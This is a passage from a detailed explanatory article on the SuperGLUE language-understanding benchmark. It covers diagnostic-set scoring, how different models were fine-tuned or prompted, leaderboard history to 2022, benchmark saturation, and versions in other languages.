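A system that always gives the same answer gets perfect parity, because it treats both halves of every pair alike, but its accuracy is only 50. Random guessing also gives an accuracy of about 50, with a parity of about 50. In 2019, BERT answered 174 of the 178 pairs consistently, for a parity of 97.8, but its accuracy was 51.7, so it had hardly learned the task. Wang and colleagues warn that high parity is meaningless without high accuracy. They add that even a good result on both doesn't prove a system unbiased, since the set covers only one kind of bias and has no gender-neutral or non-binary pronouns.

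### Vega v2 and the cost of not counting

The next table compares systems on RTE, which counts toward the SuperGLUE score, and on the unscored diagnostic sets. The 2019 results come from Wang and colleagues. The others, including the human scores, are leaderboard figures that Tedeschi and colleagues reprint in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

| System | RTE accuracy | AX-b (MCC × 100) | AX-g parity |
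|---|---|---|---|
| Word-averaging baseline, 2019 | 49.7 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| Best BERT baseline, 2019 | 79.0 | 38.0 | 99.4 |
| ERNIE 3.0 (Baidu) | 92.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| Turing NLR v5 (Microsoft) | 94.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| PaLM 540B (Google) | 94.1 | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| ST-MoE-32B (Google) | 93.5 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| Vega v2 (JD.com) | 96.0 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| People | 93.6 | 76.6 | 99.3 |

Vega v2, which led the benchmark with 91.3, has the same diagnostic scores as a 2019 baseline that ignores word order. Always giving the same answer would produce their perfect gender parity on AX-g. On AX-b, it would give exactly 0.0, but a few exceptions can lower the score to −0.4. For instance, if 460 of the pairs were entailments, a system that answered "entailment" only 15 times and was right six times would score −0.4.

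This can't be a fair measure of Vega v2, which had the best RTE score of the five leading systems. The other four scored between 67.8 and 72.9 on AX-b, and a model that judges entailment correctly 96% of the time on one set would not drop to guessing on another. The team most likely filled the required files with a default answer, although the rules ask for predictions from the RTE model. The Vega v2 technical report omits both diagnostic sets from its results.

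Submitting a default answer for the diagnostic sets lost no points, whereas genuine predictions would have taken some work and could only have exposed a weakness. A default answer even produced the highest parity score in the table. Tedeschi and colleagues, who criticise claims of "superhuman" performance, write that machines outperform people on 6 of SuperGLUE's 10 tasks, counting the diagnostic sets. The sixth is AX-g, where only Vega v2 scores above humans, and that result is probably a default answer.

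AX-b was still useful for the systems that answered it. The best score rose from 38.0 to 72.9 in about three years but stayed below the human estimate, even after systems had overtaken people on the overall average. The remaining 3.7-point gap is not firm evidence that people are better, because the human estimate probably rests on 100 pairs and could easily be off by six points.

The organisers could have scored AX-g by the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, which equals accuracy minus half the share of pairs answered inconsistently. On that metric, a system that always gives the same answer would score 50, random guessing about 25 and people 99.3. The organisers could also have left out any system that did no better than guessing on AX-b.

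## How models are made to answer: fine-tuning, text output and prompts

A SuperGLUE score depends on both the model and the procedure used to get answers from it, including the layout of the input, the form of the answer and any training on the task's examples. On COPA, BERT scored 70.6 after training on the task's 400 examples. A year later GPT-3 scored 92.0 without that training, and published results for ChatGPT in 2023 range from 58.0 to 82.0.

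COPA's question about the shadow on the grass illustrates each procedure. The two possible causes are "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut."

### A copy of BERT for every task

BERT converts each word of its input, along with a special marker at the start, into a list of numbers called a representation. Developers commonly use the marker's representation as a summary of the whole text.

Wang and colleagues chose the simplest design they could for their baselines. For each task they took a fresh copy of BERT's large version, put a small classifier on top and trained both on the task's training set, for at most ten passes through the data. The input depended on the task's format:

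- For BoolQ, CB, RTE and WiC, they joined the two texts with a separator, and the classifier chose a label from the summary. On WiC it also received the representation of the shared word.
- For COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD, they joined each possible answer to the context and ran BERT once per answer. On the shadow question, BERT processes the opening sentence once with the rising sun and once with the cut grass. The classifier turns each result into a single number, and the higher number wins.
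- For WSC, the classifier received the representations of the pronoun and the marked noun phrase, and answered yes or no.

On COPA and ReCoRD, the classifier scores the possible answers against each other, but on MultiRC and WSC it scores each one separately. MultiRC requires separate scoring, but on WSC it was a choice that made a large difference.

These eight copies of BERT averaged 69.0. For a stronger baseline, BERT++, Wang and colleagues first trained BERT on a larger dataset that resembled the task. They used MultiNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG, which has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a described situation, for COPA. The other four tasks kept their old scores. The average rose to 71.5, with gains of 7.9 points on CB, 7.4 on RTE, 3.2 on COPA and 1.6 on BoolQ. (The text of the SuperGLUE paper gives the COPA gain from SWAG as 8 points, but only the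 3.2 in its results table fits the published average.) Both baselines used the same pretrained model, so the 2.5-point gain in the average came entirely from the training procedure.

Wang and colleagues also released jiant, a software toolkit that runs these baselines and lets developers test other models and training methods on the same tasks. Developers did not have to use it, since SuperGLUE accepts any method.

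### How RoBERTa gained 25 points on WSC

BERT answered 94 of WSC's 146 test items correctly, one fewer than a system that always answers "no". RoBERTa then raised the score from 64% to 89%. Liu and colleagues noticed that RoBERTa's developers had changed how the task was posed as well as the model.

In the sentence "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset," a model has to decide whether "he" refers to Jim. The SuperGLUE baseline adds a new classifier that predicts whether "he" and "Jim" refer to the same person. RoBERTa's developers instead replaced the pronoun with a blank and used the part of the model that had learned to predict missing words during pretraining. If "Jim" was more probable than "Kevin" in the blank, the answer was yes.

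SuperGLUE supplies only one noun phrase per item, so RoBERTa's developers used spaCy, a program that analyses sentences, to find the other candidate nouns. This turned the task back into multiple choice, which Wang and colleagues had wanted to avoid, but it didn't break their ban on sharing information between test items, because the nouns came from the same sentence.

Liu and colleagues compared six formalizations, including three intermediate versions of their own, to see what each change contributed. They trained models with each one 60 times, using randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, starting with the SuperGLUE baseline's method and ending with the method used by RoBERTa's developers. The test scores come from an ensemble of the five best runs, and the last column gives the standard deviation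 of accuracy on the development set.

| How RoBERTa received and answered the item | Test accuracy | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence; yes/no from the pronoun and the noun | 80 | 4 |
| Noun written in place of the pronoun; yes/no | 67 | 5 |
| Same training, but the nouns compete when the model answers | 86 | 6 |
| Training also covers the rival nouns, each judged alone | 77 | 8 |
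| Nouns compete during training too | 77 | 7 |
| Blank in place of the pronoun; pretrained word predictor compares the nouns | 86 | 2 |

On the 104-item development set, the newest method beat the oldest by 21.1 points with RoBERTa (about 22 items) and 10.5 points with BERT (about 11 items). These gaps probably compare runs at the 75th percentile. The gap on the test set was only six points, perhaps because choosing the five best runs hides how often the old method failed. With some methods, accuracy ranged from the level of guessing to that of the best published results, depending on the settings and on chance.

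The second and third rows give the clearest evidence, because the training is identical and only the way of reading off the answer differs. Liu and colleagues estimate that multiple choice alone adds two to six points, but the test scores in those two rows are 19 points apart, which suggests the size of the effect is uncertain. The gain probably arises because the model only has to rank Jim above Kevin and no longer needs a threshold for how probable "Jim" must be to count as a yes.

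This part of the improvement can't reflect better reasoning, since the trained model is the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system gains a lot by finding the candidate nouns, "without significantly changing the reasoning ability". But part of the rise came from a better model, since RoBERTa beat BERT when both used the newest method. The pretrained word predictor may also give access to knowledge that a new classifier can't learn to use from 554 training examples. If so, the 64% understated what BERT could do. The study can't show whether either model reached its answers by reasoning about Jim's motives or by associating words.

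Liu and colleagues found no obvious signs of a similar effect on other tasks. Even on WinoGrande, the larger collection of Winograd-style problems, comparing the candidate nouns only at answering time didn't help. But the six-point difference on WSC between the first and last rows would by itself change the overall SuperGLUE score by 0.75 points, more than DeBERTa's lead over people in January 2021. Liu and colleagues advise benchmark designers either to supply the candidate nouns or to forbid their use, and ask developers to keep to the usual formalization or say clearly when they depart from it.

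### T5: every answer is text

Google's T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, instead of using classifiers. For COPA, the input consists of the task's name, the two labelled options, the premise and the word "cause" or "effect", and the output is "True" or "False".

T5's developers give an example in which the second option is correct and the target output is "True". In the question about the shadow, the first option is correct, so the target is presumably "False". These words don't describe the answers, so T5 has to learn from the training examples which option each word stands for. Any output other than a permitted label counts as wrong, but T5's developers never saw this happen after fine-tuning.

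For WSC, T5 reads a passage with asterisks around the pronoun and writes the noun that the pronoun refers to. The answer counts as "yes" if all its words appear in the noun phrase given in the item, or if all the words of that phrase appear in the answer. T5's developers could train only on the "yes" items, because the "no" items don't state the right noun. That removed about half of the training set, and they added about 1,000 pronoun problems from another dataset.

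This format can give credit for a wrong answer. In the story about Mark and Pete, the question is whether "He" refers to Pete, and the correct answer is no. If T5 wrote "book", its output would be scored as a "no" because "book" doesn't match "Pete", and T5 would get the point. The same could happen on any of the 95 test items whose answer is "no".

Because the format is uniform, T5's five sizes give a fairly clean comparison of models under one procedure. From the smallest model, with 60 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), to the largest, with 11 billion, the COPA scores were 46.0, 71.2, 83.4, 92.0 and 94.8. Most of these differences were much larger than random variation. When T5's developers trained their baseline model ten times, the standard deviation was 2.7 points on COPA's 100 development questions and 0.4 points for the SuperGLUE average. Without pretraining,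 the same model averaged 53.0 on the development sets instead of 71.4.

T5's developers also found that the wording of the task label at the start of the input made little difference. After thousands of training steps, a model can learn the task however the label is worded. Wording matters much more when a model has few examples or none.

### Thirty-two examples, in the prompt or in training

GPT-3 is a model with 175 billion parameters that continues a given text. OpenAI tested it on SuperGLUE by few-shot prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a prompt with 32 solved examples, drawn at random from the task's training set, followed by the question. For most tasks OpenAI drew new examples for each question, but for WSC and MultiRC it used one fixed set. It stopped at 32 because more examples would not reliably fit into the 2,048 tokens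 that GPT-3 could process at once.

In the paper's appendix, the prompt for the shadow question ends with "My body cast a shadow over the grass because", and the two possible continuations are "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". A program computes how probable GPT-3 finds each continuation per token and picks the higher one, so GPT-3 doesn't write an answer itself. This turns the question into a sentence to complete, which is what GPT-3 did throughout its pretraining.

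Other tasks need a more artificial prompt. The WiC prompt gives two sentences and asks whether a word "is used in the same way in the two sentences above". The appendix lists a target answer for WiC but no wrong alternative, so GPT-3 probably had to write "yes" or "no" itself. The WSC prompt presents the task as a final exam with an answer key and, as in T5's format, asks which noun the pronoun refers to.

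In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze also used 32 examples per task, but they used them to train ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), also turns each question into a sentence with a gap. For the shadow question, one pattern gives both causes in quotation marks with "or" between them, then the opening sentence, then "because" and a blank. The model fills the blank, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the right filler.

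PET works in three steps:

1. Schick and Schütze write several patterns for a task and train three models on each.
2. All the models together label up to 20,000 further examples, taken from the benchmark's training sets with the answers removed.
3. An ordinary classifier trains on these labels and produces the final answers.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several rounds. The iPET scores come from this variant on five tasks and from PET on COPA, WSC and ReCoRD. The table gives test scores, averaging the two metrics where a task has two.

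| Task | BERT, all training examples | GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | iPET, training on 32 examples | T5, all training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 76.4 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CB | 79.65 | 63.8 | 84.35 | 95.35 |
| COPA | 70.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | 47.0 | 52.95 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 71.65 | 90.65 | 85.65 | 93.75 |
| RTE | 71.6 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
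| WSC | 64.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| Mean | 69.0 | 71.8 | 75.4 | 89.3 |

T5's developers reported an average of 88.9, but their own task scores average 89.3.

GPT-3's average is almost the same as BERT++'s 71.5, but their scores on individual tasks differ. GPT-3 was strong on COPA and ReCoRD, where the answer completes a text, and weak on WiC, RTE and CB, which all ask how two pieces of text are related. Its WiC score of 49.4 is about what guessing would give, and OpenAI tried several other phrasings of the prompt without success. Schick and Schütze note that with no examples GPT-3 scored 0.0% on WiC's development set. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half right, so GPT-3 was most likely writing something else.

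Prompting can't be the whole explanation for the chance-level score on WiC. iPET also scored at chance, although it uses a different model and trains on its examples. BERT reached 69.5 with all 5,428 training pairs, so thirty-two examples were apparently too few for the other models to learn how finely WiC separates senses.

Schick and Schütze also compared procedures on the same model, ALBERT. On the development sets of CB, RTE and MultiRC, it averaged 66.6 with PET, 43.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples, and 38.5 with the patterns but no training. ALBERT can't process a prompt with 32 examples, so they used XLNet to compare training with prompting. XLNet's accuracy on CB was 88.7% with PET and 56.3% with the examples in the prompt. However, XLNet was much smaller than GPT-3, and prompting tends to work better in larger models.

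PET also used unlabelled examples, which GPT-3 did not. Schick and Schütze checked whether the unlabelled examples explained PET's success by using the models from the first step directly. The average on the same three tasks was slightly higher without the unlabelled data, at 68.0.

### How much the wording matters

When Schick and Schütze replaced their own MultiRC patterns with GPT-3's, ALBERT's exact match on the development set fell from 37.9 to 25.4, a loss of about 119 of the 953 questions. On RTE, GPT-3's wording was better by two points. The MultiRC gap is not due to wording alone, because their own set combined several patterns and GPT-3's had only one. With both sets together, ALBERT scored 39.1 on MultiRC and 74.7 on RTE, higher than with either set alone, so using several wordings protected against a bad one.

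Small details can matter as much, such as how a model fills in an answer of several words like "The sun was rising". ALBERT scored 90.0% on COPA's development set when it started with the most probable word and continued one word at a time, but 77.0% when it predicted all the words at once.

The choice of examples also affects scores. With three random sets of 32 examples, PET's macro F1 on CB was 76.2, 57.4 and 84.0. Accuracy ranged only from 82.1% to 87.5%, a difference of three items out of 56, so a few neutral items probably caused most of the variation in F1. OpenAI's researchers told Schick and Schütze that the exact choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3. Schick and Schütze suspect this is because GPT-3 gained less from its examples than PET did.

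Models are easier to compare when they are given the same prompts. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that DeBERTa, given GPT-3's SuperGLUE prompts and no fine-tuning, clearly outperformed GPT-3. DeBERTa belongs to the BERT family, which developers had normally used only with fine-tuning. The result suggests that the division in 2020 between prompted models and fine-tuned ones was partly a habit.

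### ChatGPT in 2023

ChatGPT answers in free text, which a researcher has to turn into a label. In May 2023 Declerck and colleagues listed the scores it got without examples or fine-tuning: 58.0 on COPA, 64.6 on WiC, 86.8 on BoolQ, 89.3 on CB and 85.2 on RTE. They set ChatGPT aside as far from human level. The WiC figure comes from *ChatGPT* (2023), in which the chatbot scored below the best specialised system on all 25 language tasks tested.

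The other four figures come from an earlier version of *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The current version gives ChatGPT 78.0 on COPA for direct answers, up from 58.0, and 82.0 when it was asked to think step by step. The researchers ran these tests between 15 and 21 June 2023. The BoolQ and RTE scores changed by less than a point, and the CB score stayed the same. The 20-point change on COPA is too large to be sampling error. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the researchers may have changed the prompt or the way they read its answers. The earlier COPA score alone made ChatGPT look much worse than GPT-3 at judging causes.

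For the step-by-step results, Qin and colleagues used two prompts. The first adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question, and the model writes its reasoning. The second gives that reasoning back to the model and asks for the final answer. The effect on COPA varied greatly between three OpenAI models:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 74.0 | 85.0 |
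| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 93.0 | 64.0 |
| ChatGPT | 78.0 | 82.0 |

GPT-3.5 ranked first of the three models on COPA when it answered directly and last when it wrote out an explanation, so which model is best at the task depends on the prompt. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often wrote reasonable explanations of commonsense questions and then gave the wrong answer.

ChatGPT also sometimes broke the format, answering "It is unclear" on BoolQ although the instructions asked for yes or no. Qin and colleagues think this may have lowered its score. Such an answer might be sensible for some BoolQ passages, but the benchmark accepts only yes or no. Fine-tuned systems learn this from thousands of examples.

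All the scores from Qin and colleagues' study come from the public development sets, whereas leaderboard systems answered the hidden test sets.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now score chat and reasoning models much as Qin and colleagues did. The model receives the question with instructions, often writes out its reasoning, and then states an answer that a program compares with the answer key. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on seven of the eight tasks, with step-by-step reasoning and no solved examples. They left out ReCoRD because its answers are names taken from the passage.

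They also fine-tuned small open models with a classifier on top, as Wang and colleagues had done with BERT. The table compares Gemini with one of these models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For tasks with two metrics, it gives the average.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88.8 | 90.7 |
| CB | 87.55 | 85.95 |
| COPA | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 72.65 | 75.9 |
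| RTE | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| WiC | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| WSC | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Mean | 86.4 | 86.3 |

The two averages are nearly equal, and T5 averaged 88.6 on the same seven tasks in 2019. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than T5 on COPA and WSC, where people agree almost perfectly on the answers. T5 was ahead on the other five, most clearly on CB and WiC, but it could learn the labelling conventions of those two tasks from the training sets, while Gemini had only the instructions. These scores therefore don't show that T5 understood English better than Gemini.

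Xu and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training the small models both to choose the right label and to reproduce explanations that Gemini had written. On test questions, the models used only the classifier, so Llama 3.1 8B answered about a hundred times faster than if it had written out its reasoning. Its average score rose from 86.3 to 87.5, above Gemini's. When the researchers attached the explanations to the wrong examples, the average fell to 82.5, so the content of the explanations evidently mattered. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be chance.

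Xu and colleagues' scores are more comparable to the leaderboard's than most recent scores are, because they match the sizes of the hidden test sets. Gemini's 98.4 on COPA is 492 correct answers out of 500, and its 94.5 on WSC is 138 out of 146. But their mean covers only seven of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and Gemini answered without the training examples that leaderboard systems normally used.

Other recent papers depart further from the official benchmark. *ChunkFT* (2026), on fine-tuning large models with less memory, uses only BoolQ, COPA, WSC and WiC. *All You Need is One* (2025), on adapting a model by training a single added vector, uses six tasks and lists only F1a for MultiRC. Using F1a alone can raise the average. Llama 3.1 scored 88.9 on MultiRC by F1a and 75.9 by the official metric, the mean of F1a and exact match. That difference would add about two points to a six-task average.

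*IAPT* (2024), which presents another efficient way of adapting large models, splits the public development sets of its smaller tasks in half and tests on one half. For COPA that leaves 50 questions, so each answer is worth two percentage points. These papers mainly compare training methods with one another on the same items, so it doesn't matter much that their scores can't be compared with the human score of 89.8.

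## SuperGLUE as a yardstick: its rise, its saturation and its effect on later evaluation

From the summer of 2019 to October 2022, the top SuperGLUE score rose from 71.5 to 91.3. Nine tenths of that rise came by the end of October 2019. The table lists the systems that took the lead, with their scores on the leaderboard of 8 October 2022. RoBERTa had dropped out of the top ten by then, so its score comes from *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a survey of language models.

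| Date | System | Score | Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | BERT++ (SuperGLUE team) | 71.5 | 0.34 billion | Extra training on related datasets |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 84.6 | 0.36 billion | More text, longer pretraining, new format for WSC |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google) | 89.3 | 11 billion | Size and more text |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa ensemble (Microsoft) | 90.3 | 1.5 billion in the single model | New design, several models combined |
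| July 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 (Baidu) | 90.6 | 10 billion | Text plus a database of facts |
| Late 2021 | Turing NLR v5 (Microsoft) | 90.9 | 5.4 billion | New pretraining task |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B (Google) | 91.2 | 269 billion, only some active at once | Size without the usual cost |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 (JD.com) | 91.3 | 6 billion | Targeted pretraining, help for small tasks |

### More text and more parameters

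Facebook researchers made RoBERTa by keeping BERT's design and pretraining it for longer on about ten times as much text. It beat BERT++ by 13.1 points on SuperGLUE. Nearly a quarter of that gain came from WSC, where the researchers had also changed how the model answered.

Google's T5, which has about thirty times as many parameters as RoBERTa, followed within three months. It brought the top score to within a point of the human estimate five months after the trial version of SuperGLUE appeared.

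Wang and colleagues had predicted that significant progress would require "substantive innovations" in areas such as transfer between tasks and learning from few examples, but most of the progress in 2019 came from extending methods that already worked. They also expected the remaining gaps with human performance on RTE and the Winograd problems to be hard to close. The best RTE accuracy at the time was 86.3%, nearly eight points below people. T5 scored 92.5 a few months later, and Turing NLR v5 passed the human score with 94.1. On the Winograd problems, the best accuracy was 90.4% in GLUE's format, against about 96% for people. Vega v2 eventually scored 98.6 on WSC.

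### Two points in three years

After T5, larger models no longer reliably scored higher. DeBERTa has about a seventh of T5's parameters, yet a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9. Microsoft credited three techniques. DeBERTa stores a word's meaning and its position in two separate lists of numbers, whereas BERT merges them into one. It also uses absolute positions when it predicts missing words. If "store" and "mall" are both missing from "a new store opened beside the new mall", the words around each gap look alike, so their positions in the sentence help to tell them apart. Microsoft also trained the model to give the same answer when its numerical input changed slightly. Combining several models added another 0.4 points.

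Microsoft trained Turing NLR v5 to find and correct words that a helper model had replaced in a text. The company says in *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* that the model matched other recent models with half the parameters and half the pretraining compute.

JD.com's team looked for words that its model still predicted wrongly after a million steps of ordinary pretraining. In "Thomas Edison was an American inventor and businessman", for example, the model gave "American" a probability of 0.40 and "excellent" 0.44. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* describes how the team then deliberately hid such words during another 50,000 steps of training. For CB, COPA and WSC, the tasks with the fewest training examples, the team trained only a short prompt made of numbers, starting from the prompt for a related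 task. The WSC prompt was a good starting point for CB, and the RTE prompt was a good one for COPA.

Google made a similar gain without a larger model. T5 with Unsupervised Data Generation, in which a language model writes extra training examples, scored 90.4, 1.1 points more than plain T5. About four fifths of the difference came from the same three tasks. This is probably the system listed earlier on the leaderboard as T5 + Meena, which also scored 90.4 in July 2021 and no longer appeared in the top ten in October 2022.

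The tasks with the least training data also have the smallest test sets, so these late gains depend on a small number of answers. Vega v2 beat ST-MoE-32B on four tasks and lost on the other four, including BoolQ and MultiRC by about two points each. Its overall lead was 0.12 points, and two more mistakes on WSC would have put it second.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 90.4, and the JD.com team concluded that scaling models up arbitrarily "might not be cost-effective". SuperGLUE can't support that conclusion, because there was about a point left to gain on it, too little to show much of a far larger model's improvement. Google also designed PaLM to answer a wide range of prompts, an ability the SuperGLUE average doesn't measure.

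### How little room was left

SuperGLUE's rules let a team use a different system for each task. A team that used the best system from the October 2022 top ten for each task would have scored 92.1, only 0.8 points above the record. MultiRC and WiC account for about 70% of the gap between that score and 100, and both have many labels that a careful reader could dispute. The highest achievable score is therefore some way below 100, though nobody knows how far. Scores on WiC barely rose, from 76.9 for T5 in 2019 to 77.4 for Vega v2.

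*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) lists three reasons why scores on a benchmark may stop rising: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. Language models kept improving after 2022, which rules out stalled technology for SuperGLUE. The other two reasons probably reinforced each other, since researchers have little reason to work on a benchmark where they can gain only a few tenths of a point.

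Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a way to measure saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the highest yet observed. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth systems with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two systems' scores. An index near 1 means the gap is much smaller than chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large test sets do not dominate.

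In October 2022, SuperGLUE's highest and fifth-highest scores were 91.3 and 90.4. The benchmark has about 20,300 test items, which the formula treats as 143, so its saturation index is 0.93, in the "very high" band. With the real test sizes and equal weight for each task, the gap between the two scores is about two standard errors and the index is about 0.02, in the "low" band, so the band depends on the sample size used. Akhtar and colleagues found in a similar check that only 18.3% of their 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band when they switched to full test sizes, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for judging whether a particular one is saturated.

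A study of 60 benchmarks found saturation in 29, more commonly among older ones. Private test data did not seem to help much, although only four of the benchmarks had it. SuperGLUE's history suggests the same. Its hidden labels made cheating harder, but they did nothing to slow the improvement in models that raised the scores.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Vega v2 still holds the record. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, an unofficial tracker, calls the benchmark effectively retired and reports no meaningful new submissions since late 2022. It is not a careful source, since its chart of SuperGLUE scores starts in 2018, before SuperGLUE existed, with a BERT score from GLUE. But its list of top entries matches the one in JD.com's report, and later publications on AI progress contain no higher score.

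According to CodeSOTA, none of the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini or Llama models has a SuperGLUE entry, because their developers report results on other tests. The rules would allow them to enter, but a competitive entry usually involves fine-tuning on every task, and the companies sell general models that people use through prompts. Vega v2's record of 91.3 is therefore not a measure of how well the models of 2026 understand English. They are far more capable than Vega v2, but nobody has had a reason to train one for this benchmark.

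### From a leaderboard to a chart of human ability

Microsoft's announcement of January 2021 is the best-known public use of the score. The company called DeBERTa's result a milestone toward general AI, but said the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration, whereas DeBERTa had trained on examples of every task. Microsoft also said the technology would go into the models behind Bing, Office and other products.

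The technology news site VentureBeat reported on the day of the announcement that models from Microsoft and Google had passed the human baselines. It warned that SuperGLUE was an imperfect and incomplete test of language ability. Samuel Bowman, one of the benchmark's creators, told the site that no successor was coming soon and that SuperGLUE probably couldn't detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin", which turned out to be one point.

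When Turing NLR v5 took the lead, Microsoft wrote that the result reaffirmed its commitment to "smarter, more responsible AI product experiences". The score is weak evidence of responsibility, because it excludes SuperGLUE's gender-bias test, on which the model was less consistent than people.

Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the annual AI Index, has used SuperGLUE in its reports for longer than most developers have. The 2021 edition gave the benchmark a section and suggested that it might soon need harder tasks or a replacement. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* still charted SuperGLUE scores, with Vega v2 at the top, and described performance as "continuing to saturate". Stanford HAI's news article on that edition, *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), said it was time to re-evaluate the tests. The *AI Index Report 2024* named SuperGLUE, the image test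 ImageNet and the reading test SQuAD as saturated benchmarks that had pushed researchers to build harder ones.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026* no longer have a section on SuperGLUE, but they still include it as one line in the chart that compares AI with people. The chart shows each benchmark's best score for each year as a percentage of the human score, so Vega v2's 91.3 becomes 102% and a perfect score would be 111%.

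In December 2025 the bank MUFG reused the 2025 chart for its clients in *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), which labels the line "English language understanding". The line's starting value of 94% matches RoBERTa's score of 84.6, and the 102% among its later values matches Vega v2's score. T5 had already reached 99% of the human score by October 2019, so the line would have been almost flat if it had started with the best system of that year. A client might reasonably conclude from the chart that AI overtook people at understanding English in the early 2020s, but the evidence for this is a lead of 1.5 points over crowdworkers on eight tasks.

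The 2026 edition states that "frontier systems now meet or exceed" human performance on SuperGLUE, among other long-running benchmarks. Current models probably could do so, but the score behind the statement dates from 2022.

*On General Language Understanding* (2023) gives two possible explanations for models passing the human score. Either machines had achieved general language understanding, or the benchmarks had failed to capture its breadth. The paper reports that the field had settled on the second explanation. The argument for it was strong for the fine-tuned systems of 2022, many of which could do little beyond the tasks they had trained on. The first explanation has since become much more plausible because of what general models can do outside SuperGLUE.

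### A contest that counted energy

The SuperGLUE leaderboard doesn't show how much computation went into each score. JD.com used 320 graphics processors for 30 days to pretrain Vega v2, about 230,000 processor-hours.

In 2020 Wang and Wolf organised a contest on the SuperGLUE tasks that also measured how much energy each system used to answer the test questions. It drew six submissions. Entrants made their systems 20 times as efficient as a standard BERT baseline and lost less than one point of performance. For a system at BERT's level, the overall SuperGLUE score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the loss was hardly larger than chance variation.

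This result is more useful than most of the small gains at the top of the leaderboard, since it shows that developers could run a model of known quality on far less energy. But BERT was already about 20 points behind T5 by then, so the contest didn't show how little energy a system could use and still match the best scores. It also counted only the energy for answering questions, not for training.

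### Versions in other languages

Researchers copied SuperGLUE's design in other languages, but they differed over whether to copy its questions.

In 2020, Tatiana Shavrina led the development of a Russian version of SuperGLUE, whose average she later criticised in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*. Her team collected Russian material for each task instead of translating the English items. Russian SuperGLUE has nine tasks because the diagnostic set counts towards the average. This removes the incentive to submit a default answer for that set, as Vega v2's developers probably did on the English version. Including it also lowers the human score to about 81, since people find the diagnostic set hard.

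The Russian version had shortcuts like those researchers had found in COPA and the Winograd sentences. In 2021 Iazykova and colleagues showed that simple hand-written rules, such as checking for particular words, often scored close to pretrained models on its tasks and sometimes beat them. New items can contain new clues even when they follow the format of an existing benchmark.

Aleš Žagar and Marko Robnik-Šikonja took the opposite approach in their 2022 Slovene version, which combined machine and human translation. Translation saves a lot of work and makes scores in the two languages easier to compare, but it also carries over any wrong labels in the original. It can't work for WiC, because the two senses of "board" in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows" need different Slovene words, so the translated sentences no longer share a word to compare. In Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja's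 tests, a model pretrained only on Slovene did better than multilingual ones, but Slovene systems remained behind the best English ones.

In 2024 Jan Pfister and Andreas Hotho published SuperGLEBer, a German benchmark that keeps little of SuperGLUE beyond the name. Its tasks include labelling the words in a sentence and judging how similar two sentences are. It has 29 tasks, more than three times as many as SuperGLUE, so one odd task has less influence on the result. The Korean benchmark KLUE, from 2021, has eight tasks, like SuperGLUE, but its developers built all of them from scratch.

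Google's XTREME series extended the idea to many languages. Its second version, XTREME-R (2021), has ten tasks and covers 14 language families, as Tedeschi and colleagues note. These projects all kept the mix of tasks, and most kept the public ranking. The hidden test set and the human score were harder to copy because they need continuing work and money.

### What later benchmarks changed

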